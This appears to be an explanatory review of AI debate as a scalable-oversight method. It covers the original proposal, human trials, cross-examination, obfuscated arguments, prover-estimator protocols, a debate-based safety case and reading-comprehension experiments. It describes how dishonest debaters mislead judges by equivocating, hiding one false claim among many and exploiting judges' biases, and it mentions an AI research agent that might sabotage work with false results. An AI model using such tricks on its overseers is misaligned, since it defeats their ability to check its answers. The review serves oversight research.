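# Can Debate Settle Disputes About Premises? Evidence from AI Debate Experiments, Courts and Forecasters

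## Premises, inferences and what a judge is asked to decide

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided.

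Debate was proposed to fill a gap in existing training methods. A person can demonstrate an easy task, and can recognise a good attempt at a harder one they could not demonstrate, such as making a robot do a backflip. Neither approach works when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until what remains is simple enough for the person to judge. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how a weak overseer can supervise a more capable system.

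In the original game, each model states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The game is zero-sum, and the judge decides which model said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge may never hear about other considerations, such as the beaches. A model that switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through would lose, since switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. The paper's announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the models as moving to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until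 they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

A single line of argument can be enough because each model picks the line it predicts will win. If that line fails, the others would probably have failed too. The scheme depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues state as a claim to test. Theorists have since developed formal versions of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes their rules as constraining the debaters and specifying how the judge should evaluate them. Courts have used adversarial procedures for far longer.

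The holiday example ends conveniently, at a fact about passports that anyone can look up. Plenty of disputes end somewhere less convenient.

### Premises and inferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. A premise is a claim that the argument starts from and does not itself support. An inference is the step from some claims to another that is said to follow from them.

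Logicians judge an argument's premises and inferences separately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The argument "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time machine; so all toasters are time machines" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

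Suppose a city councillor with one free evening must decide whether the city should close its centre to cars. Model A argues for closure and model B against it. A opens like this:

1. Any measure that clears the air in the centre reduces traffic there.
2. Closing the centre to cars reduces traffic there.
3. So closing the centre to cars clears the air there.

B accepts both premises but disputes that the conclusion follows from them. B points out that banning bicycles would also reduce traffic, so by the same reasoning it would clear the air. The councillor can see the fault without knowing anything about pollution, because the argument has the same form as "all basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball". B has won the exchange, but closing the centre might still clear the air, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

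Debate is most promising for faults of this sort. Irving and colleagues imagine two models disputing a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The models narrow the dispute to one step: a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still check that step, but only because both models accept the three claims before "so".

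Now let A argue more carefully:

1. Closing the centre to cars would make the air there cleaner.
2. Closing it would not reduce the shops' takings.
3. The city should adopt any measure that makes the air cleaner without reducing the shops' takings.
4. So the city should close the centre to cars.

The step is valid. B accepts the claim about the air and the principle about what the city should do, but denies the claim about the shops. B argues that many of the shops' customers come by car and will drive to the retail park instead, so takings will fall. This reasoning is also valid, so checking every step on both sides doesn't help the councillor decide.

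The distinction between the two kinds of fault is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A could have made the first argument valid by adding the premise "any measure that reduces traffic clears the air". The bicycle ban would then be a reason to reject that premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, "my table is circular, therefore it is not square", to which some logicians add the unstated premise that nothing is both circular and square. A debater whose inference is shown to be faulty can usually add the missing step as a premise and defend it, so a debate that exposes faulty reasoning will turn some disputes about inferences into disputes about premises.

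Most policy arguments do not aim to be logically valid. A result in one town makes the same result more likely in another but does not guarantee it, and the judge has to decide how much more likely. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

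### Where the challenges stop

Whether a claim is a premise depends on its role in an argument. If B denies that the shops' takings would hold up, A can argue that they probably would, because shops in a neighbouring town took as much after it closed its centre three years ago as they had before, and the two places are alike in the ways that matter. The claim about takings is now the conclusion of an argument with two new premises. B can challenge either premise, and A can defend it with another argument.

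This is an old problem. Agrippa, a Greek sceptic of about the first century, is credited with observing that a chain of reasons must go on for ever, run in a circle or stop at a bare assumption. A debate's length limit rules out an endless chain, and an opponent can expose a circular one. That leaves a claim that nobody defends further, and the councillor has to decide how to treat it.

Sometimes the judge can check a claim outside the debate, as when the neighbouring town publishes its shops' takings and the councillor reads the report. Sometimes the judge already accepts the claim, as when the councillor has shopped in both places for years and thinks they are much alike. If neither is the case, the debate is a standoff. A insists that drivers would switch to the bus, B insists that they would not, neither has anything to add, and the councillor has no idea who is right. *AI Safety Needs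 Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for debate experiments with people in place of the models, says an experiment is useful only if the judge can check some facts, either by looking them up or by recognising them as true. Its example of a hopeless debate is one over a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not.

A premise that the judge already accepts may be false. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge believes, because people tend to rate arguments by their prior beliefs instead of by their logic, a tendency called belief bias. They also raise the reverse case, in which both debaters accept a premise and the judge does not. Suppose both debaters accept that some car trips disappear when a road closes, but the councillor is sure that every trip moves to the next street. A relies on the premise without defending it, B has no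 incentive to defend it either, and A loses because the councillor rejects a claim that neither debater disputed.

### Six kinds of disputed premise

What the councillor can do at the end of the chain depends a good deal on what sort of claim is waiting there. The quarrel over the city centre could come down to any of these:

- What a record contains. A cites the neighbouring town's annual report for the claim that takings held steady. B replies that the figure covers the whole town, retail park included. Anyone with the report can look.
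- What a witness saw. A shopkeeper from that town remembers the main street standing empty on Saturdays in the first winter. Nobody counted the shoppers, so the councillor has only the shopkeeper's word.
- What the science shows. A argues that exhaust fumes, at the levels measured in the centre, cause asthma in children. B argues that the studies have not separated the fumes from the damp housing in the same districts. The councillor can read every study and still lack the training to weigh them.
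- How likely a future event is. Perhaps half the people who now drive in will be taking the bus within two years, perhaps a tenth. Events will settle it, but after the vote.
- What a word means. A calls a centre "closed to cars" even if taxis and residents may drive in, and B does not. The two could agree about every vehicle on every street and still disagree about that sentence.
- What matters, and how much. Cleaner air for people who live in the centre may mean a harder journey for an elderly visitor who cannot manage the bus. A and B could agree on all the facts and still rank the two differently.

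One short sentence can contain several of these. "The closure hurt trade next door" depends on the figures in the report, on whether the closure or a recession caused the change in them, and on whether a dip of two per cent counts as "hurt". Debate is useful here even before anything is settled, because it encourages the models to narrow their dispute by specifying which of these claims they disagree about.

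### What it would mean to resolve a dispute

AI researchers usually consider a question resolved by debate if the judge reaches the true answer, even if the debaters still disagree. A model that is rewarded only for winning has no incentive to concede.

Argumentation theorists more often focus on the parties. In *Splitting a Difference of Opinion*, van Laar and Krabbe (2016) adopt a definition from two earlier theorists, under which a difference of opinion is resolved when the arguments lead the doubter to accept a standpoint or its defender to withdraw it. When each side has its own proposal, they count nine possible outcomes, of which only three are full resolutions: the first side persuades the second, the second persuades the first, or both give up their own proposals without accepting the other's. This kind of convergence requires some common ground. *Reasonable Non-Agreement In Critical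 Discussions* (2010) describes an ideal discussion with an opening stage in which the parties agree on their starting points, but in a dispute about premises, the starting points are what they disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that argument reliably leads to consensus only under quite specific conditions, including a good deal of prior agreement about what counts as compelling evidence.

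People can also reach a decision that both sides accept as fair without convincing each other. Van Laar and Krabbe give the example of the 2012 Dutch coalition talks. The Labour Party wanted 18% renewable energy by 2020 and no tax on electricity from people's own solar panels; the Liberals wanted 14% and the tax kept. Parties in that position can trade one demand for another while each still thinks its original plan was better. In the city, the two camps might agree to keep cars out only at weekends, without finding out what closure does to the shops.

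These outcomes can easily occur separately. The councillor may judge correctly without persuading either camp, and the two camps can come to agree on something false. Standard AI debate ends with a ruling whatever the parties think. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats the requirement that the judge always rule as a limitation, and proposes a protocol that draws on mediation instead.

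### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Experimenters can measure whether judges reach the truth only if they already know it themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) acknowledges that this is awkward, because debate is meant for questions with no other source of answers, and nobody can score it on those. Experimenters therefore choose questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They could ask what figure the neighbouring town's report gives for its shops' takings, but not whether to close the city centre, because that question has no answer key.

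*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to run a debate experiment. The judge sees a question with two answers, one of them correct, and gives a starting probability for each. The experimenters randomly assign one answer to each of two debaters, who write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then take turns, and the judge can ask questions and revise the probabilities before ending the session. Because the debaters are assigned different answers, one must defend the wrong one. In the 2018 proposal, each model chose its own answer, and both could choose the same one.

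The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the length penalty, a judge who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, one who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who puts only 10% on it scores about −3.3. Judges do best by reporting what they believe and stopping when another round is unlikely to help. Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final probability on the answer that debater defended.

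A judge's accuracy after a debate means little on its own, since the judge might have known or guessed the answer. Some studies, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), therefore also have judges answer after seeing only the question and the candidate answers. Michael and colleagues introduced a more demanding comparison called consultancy. The judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues unopposed for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge has as much to read in each round. In the city example, the councillor would meet one well-informed adviser who had chosen a side by coin toss.

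The design isolates what an opponent adds. It also stands in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of this method, because the consultant tries to mislead whenever it is arguing for the wrong answer. They note that a model trained in the ordinary way may well be right more than half the time.

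Debate can look good beside consultancy partly because the coin toss so often makes the lone adviser argue for a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder form of consultancy, which still has no critic but lets the model argue for the answer it would have given anyway.

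## Cross-examination in the formal theory of debate

The 2018 proposal depends on an honest debater being able to force a dishonest one to defend the faulty part of an argument. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether that happens, using people in place of AI models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between two people who understood a physics problem, before a judge who did not. One debater had to argue honestly for the correct answer, while the other could say anything to defend a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

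The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little mathematics. One concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water: when the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and that is what it melts into.)

The early debates were free exchanges of short statements. They did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. So the team had each debater break an argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single claim and the objection to it. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. Theorists call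 this kind of narrowing debate recursive.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

Narrowing made evasion harder, but debaters could still change what their words meant from one round to the next. In one debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when air trapped inside the iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

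If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer takes up any room below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning when the opponent attacked the premise and the second when the opponent attacked the inference. An honest debater could try to explain the trick, but the rules allowed only 250 characters per argument, and the judge had to keep both meanings in mind across two rounds. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the trick did not work reliably.

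Their remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the experimenters would save a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which does not know which part of the argument is under attack, and quote its answer to the judge. If a debater's copies give different meanings, the judge can see the contradiction. Otherwise the debater is committed to one meaning, and the opponent can attack whichever part of the argument is false on that meaning.

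In a toy example, a debater falsely claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7) and supports this by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once here and once among the smaller primes. If the range excludes 5, it contains only 7. When the opponent asks whether 5 is included, the debater says no and loses on the claim that the range contains two primes.

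People can't be copied, so the human trials needed substitutes for saved copies of the debaters. In one, the debaters returned to the point where an ambiguous statement first appeared, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered the question in the debater's place.

Cross-examination catches a debater whose argument depends on using a word in two senses, but it does much less against one who makes a false claim and means the same thing by it every time. Suppose model A falsely tells the councillor that shops in the neighbouring town took as much after the closure as before. B can ask a dozen copies of A which shops, which years and whether the figures allow for inflation, and every copy gives the same clear answers. B can then say exactly what is in dispute, but the councillor still has to check the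 town's report to find out who is right.

The OpenAI team chose its questions with this limit in mind. It dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect or require debate to work when a debater can offer only an observation. The trials therefore covered only questions that a person could settle by understanding them, without having to observe anything.

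*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on the next round of trials, describes a "question-definer" who settled disagreements about the wording of a puzzle. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer. Debaters could ask the question-definer what the puzzle meant, and the reply counted as correct.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The later trials revealed a problem that cross-examination did not solve. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both debaters knew contained an error, though neither knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

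A debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who cannot tell whether A is true does not know which. The debater then splits each of these claims in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. An opponent who challenges one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one, and a judge who checks any single claim will almost always find it correct.

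Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is much harder. A dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some threshold and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. In this case, a judge might notice that one side's argument involves a much harder search than the other's. The physics examples contain no such clue, and the team could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question it had been studying.

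Honest arguments can also run to dozens of claims that must nearly all be true. In the partial honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison, the two sides' largest disagreement over any one claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater.

This difficulty does not arise in earlier theorems, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false claim among the thousand. A real debater may not be able to find it, and the opponent can exploit that. Irving and colleagues proved that with unlimited debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, a class that includes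 problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

This matters for premises because an obfuscated argument can be valid at every step but contain one false premise hidden among a great many true ones, so the judge never reaches a dispute over that premise.

Barnes and Christiano suppose that there are broadly two ways to know something: by reasoning step by step, or by learning from many examples. They draw the wider conclusion that debate checks the first. A physicist may be rightly 90% confident of an answer because similar problems usually come out that way, yet have no argument that a layperson could verify. If an opponent denies the physicist's premise, the physicist can point to little besides experience.

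### One gate in a thousand

Theorists set ambiguity aside by replacing language with computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still always reach the right answer. They represent the question as a circuit, a network of simple components called gates. Each gate takes two inputs and gives one output, all either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The facts of the case enter at the bottom and the answer comes out at the top.

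Take a circuit of 1,024 gates. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, 1,024 bits in all.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, as Alice wrote it, does not follow from the two values that feed it. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, he needs 10 bits to name it.
3. The judge reads Bob's 10 bits, Alice's value for that gate and the two values that feed it. That makes log₂(1,024) + 3 = 13 bits.

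Suppose Bob names gate 700, an AND gate. The judge finds that Alice wrote 0 for it and 1 for both gates that feed it. An AND gate with two 1s as inputs outputs 1, so Alice's 0 is wrong and Bob wins.

Thirteen bits are enough because the judge only has to check the one gate Bob points to. If the true answer is 1 and Alice gets every gate right, her last gate reads 1, and Bob wins by pointing to it. To make the last gate read 0, she has to get some gate wrong, and Bob points to that one instead. If the true answer is 0, she can fill in every value correctly, and Bob has nothing to point to. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, so a circuit of about a million gates needs 23 bits.

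Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although it involves no questioning. It resembles the OpenAI version in that Alice commits to every detail before she knows which one Bob will attack.

Some gates take their values straight from the facts at the bottom of the circuit. When Bob names one of those gates, the judge reads the facts without error. The model therefore contains no disputes about premises. The councillor's valid argument would make a very small circuit, with one input for "the air would be cleaner", one for "takings would hold up", and an AND gate that outputs "close the centre". Debate protects the councillor against an Alice who miscalculates the AND. But A and B disagree about whether the second input should be a 1, and in the model the judge simply reads that value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how the judge's workload would change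 if some values came from human judgement.

### When a person supplies the premise

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), does include human judgement. It represents this judgement as an oracle, an outside source of answers that the protocol consults and does not question. The oracle can also stand for sources such as search results and sensor readings. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, while the judge can consult it directly, which for human judgement means asking people.

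"Doubly efficient" means neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an unreasonable amount of work. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For tasks that are not too sensitive to small errors, the judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however long the task is. A developer training a model to draft contracts could then show human raters only a few sentences of each contract. But the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could in principle check from beginning to end.

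Because people disagree, one version of the protocol treats each answer as a draw from a population of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Model A leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a rater would call it clearly flawed. Model B can accept this estimate or stop the debate, which sends the question to human raters. A wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

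How close the match must be depends on how much the final answer would change if the raters' answers changed slightly. If the probability of the final answer never moves by more than the largest change in the raters' probabilities, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to this one question and a match to within 1/600. Running the check that way would be impractical, but the result matters for the theory because the number of answers does not grow with the length of the task.

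The check tests whether A predicted the raters' judgments correctly, not whether the study has a flaw. Suppose the study is sound, but three in four raters mistake its unusual design for a blunder. If A gives a probability of 3/4 and the raters split 3 to 1, A wins. A model that correctly identified the study as sound, and therefore gave a probability of 1/10, would lose.

Asking more people does not help, because it reduces only the noise, meaning the luck of which people happened to answer. With 100 raters, the share who see a flaw will typically land within about four percentage points of 75%, and with 10,000 within about half a point. The judge gets a more precise estimate, but the systematic error in it is unchanged.

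The theorems hold whether or not the oracle is right about the world, because they define a correct answer as the one that the full computation would give with the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Writing out the whole argument gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that the debaters could explore a small part of an argument too long to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to recursive debate and deals with obfuscated arguments by giving the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one.

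1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol works out what these imply for the claim as a whole and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If the two differ, Alice gains in proportion to the gap when she bet in the right direction and loses in proportion when she bet in the wrong one.
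4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 on it for higher stakes.
5. In the last round the oracle answers, and the protocol compares Bob's latest probability with that answer.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she tries the same thing in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that she cannot locate herself, whereas in the older protocol Bob would have lost for failing to find it.

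The rule also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If her argument needs a hundred subclaims to all be true, and Bob treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 99%, he will give the whole argument only 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small errors in their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A chain of a hundred claims that must all be true has ρ = 100.

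Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument: the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If Alice can find no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. They accept this as the safer mistake. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

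*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a later protocol that covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or draw one subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it. If she claims that two-thirds do, but the majority is really against her, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed. Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these if he picks a supporting paper at random. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can object on that ground, and Alice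 then loses the debate.

With three rounds like the first, each with 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 end points. Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer in each run, so about 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that an honest Bob wins on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, but under the older rules Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. The paper includes a proof that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it can only put questions to human judgement and cannot examine how that judgement works.

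Bob can play this game well without any opinion on which papers are bad, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. But at the end somebody has to judge one paper, and Alice wins if her answer about it matches the oracle's. So if reviewers in that field habitually accept a certain kind of bad paper, she can rely on such papers as often as she likes. Stability protects a conclusion against a few wrong premises, but it gives little protection when the person checking the premises makes the same mistake about most of them.

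### More judges

In a recursive debate, one ruling on a narrow claim can decide the whole question, so the judge's errors matter a great deal. Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine this problem in a 2026 paper. An obvious remedy is to replace the judge with a jury.

When jurors decide independently, enlarging the jury makes its majority more accurate if each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time with seven jurors and about 98% with 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 29% and 2%.

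This can happen even when jurors are right more often than not on average. Imagine jurors who are each right on 90% of half the questions and 30% of the other half, where a common misconception misleads them. Each juror scores 60% overall. A jury of seven gets nearly all of the first half right but only about 13% of the second, so it scores about 56% overall, which is worse than any one juror alone.

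Independent judges are also hard to find. Jurors who learned physics from the same textbook will repeat its errors, and seven copies of one AI model may judge little better than one copy. Researchers have tried panels of judges in debates about contested scientific claims, where the judges' prior beliefs are part of the experiment.

### Claims that do not come apart

All these protocols assume that a debate can reduce a hard claim to something the judge can assess. Some claims may not break into parts that anyone can check in a reasonable time. For example, an argument over how much genes or upbringing shape a trait might depend on studies that would have to follow families for several generations. In other cases, the parts are as unfamiliar to the judge as the whole claim. A debater trying to convince a judge from 1800 that someone had played a video game would first have to explain electricity.

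Defenders of debate answer that the judge only has to find one side's claim more plausible than the other's, without understanding or verifying everything. The debate over a long argument can also be short, because it follows only the part that the opponent attacks. The judge from 1800 might hear only about whether a current can travel along a wire, and an opponent who denies that it can has to keep answering objections.

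Cross-examination deals fairly well with long arguments. It deals less well with disputed premises, because how plausible a premise seems depends on what the judge already believes. Someone from 1800 may well find "no picture can travel down a wire" more plausible than the truth. A demonstration would settle the matter, and so might a source that the judge trusts, but both come from outside the argument. The published examples tend to have such outside evidence available. In one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two models argue over a large change to a piece of software and end up disagreeing about which version of a code library is in use, which a person can look up.

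### Good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make a powerful system honest. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do no serious harm where it is used. The paper's safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

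The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, and Buhl and colleagues point out that this protocol allows the iceberg trick again. A debater can define a term differently from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last claim may never notice. Cross-examination would prevent this, and they hope a future protocol will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

The assumption called "good human input" deals with premises. It requires the people who judge the final claims to reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that actually come up. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones do not, and a debater could learn to make claims that exploit the judges' biases or emotions. Because a model would stand in for the human judges much of the time, the assumption also requires the model to predict their judgments without too much error.

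Buhl and colleagues make the assumption easier to meet by limiting their agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding questions that involve value judgements. They expect less moral and emotional bias in this field, though people will still reason badly in it. They also suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. Blocking such claims requires someone to know in advance which kinds those are.

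A developer could test the judges with trial debates. In mathematics, it could compare their rulings with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse where nobody has the answers. In those areas, it could check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether the judges show biases that psychologists have described, but these checks would miss any bias that nobody has noticed yet. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not know how much systematic error would be acceptable.

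## Debates about a hidden text, with quotations the judge can trust

A judge's biases do less damage when the judge can look up the disputed premise. Many early debate experiments concerned premises of this kind, about what happens in a short story. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it, and the judge knew which quotations were genuine. The councillor would be in a similar position if the neighbouring town kept its annual report private but let models A and B show the councillor a few lines at a time.

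### The stories and the quotation tool

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that researchers at New York University compiled to test reading comprehension. For debates, experimenters mostly used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They kept the hard questions, which most readers got wrong after less than a minute with the story but answered correctly with unlimited time. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

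Fiction suits these debates because the judge is unlikely to know the answer already. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started within five percentage points of even odds in 91% of debates.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version of the quotation tool. A debater encloses a passage in quotation tags, and a program checks whether it appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the passage marked as verified if it matches and unverified if it doesn't. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge also sees where in the story each quotation comes from.

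The tool guarantees only that the quoted words occur in the story. It does not check who speaks them, whether the speaker is lying or what comes next. Khan and colleagues' program also ignores punctuation, so a debater could even quote a character's question as a statement. But without the tool, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot, and the judge could not tell.

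### From no benefit to a large one

The first experiments found that debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story on screen. With the story alone, they answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to 72% to 74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68% to 72%.

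The arguments may have failed because nobody rebutted them, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

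Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long each debate lasted and never showed the judge the whole story. They suspect that judges in the earlier experiments learned enough from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the debaters. Their 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debating team, took turns debating and judging. They also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued and people judged.

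Khan and colleagues had AI models do all the arguing. In their main test, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument and a second copy picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and both people and AI models served as judges. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which nobody opposes the adviser.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
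|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 54% | 76% |

Given only the question and the two answers, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time and their AI judges 48%, so debate helped a great deal. The evidence from human debaters is weaker. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the consultancies began only in the last few months of the project, with a somewhat different mix of people. The gap between debate and consultancy was still statistically significant after Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging, but only barely (p = 0.049).

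Their GPT-4 debaters probably failed to beat consultancy because they quoted badly. They quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated something the judge had already seen. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. All these models are now far out of date, so the results are better evidence about the set-up than about what AI debaters can do.

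Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could show the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, judges did worst when debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human judges, who gained from the extracts but not from the arguments.

### One question, argued four times

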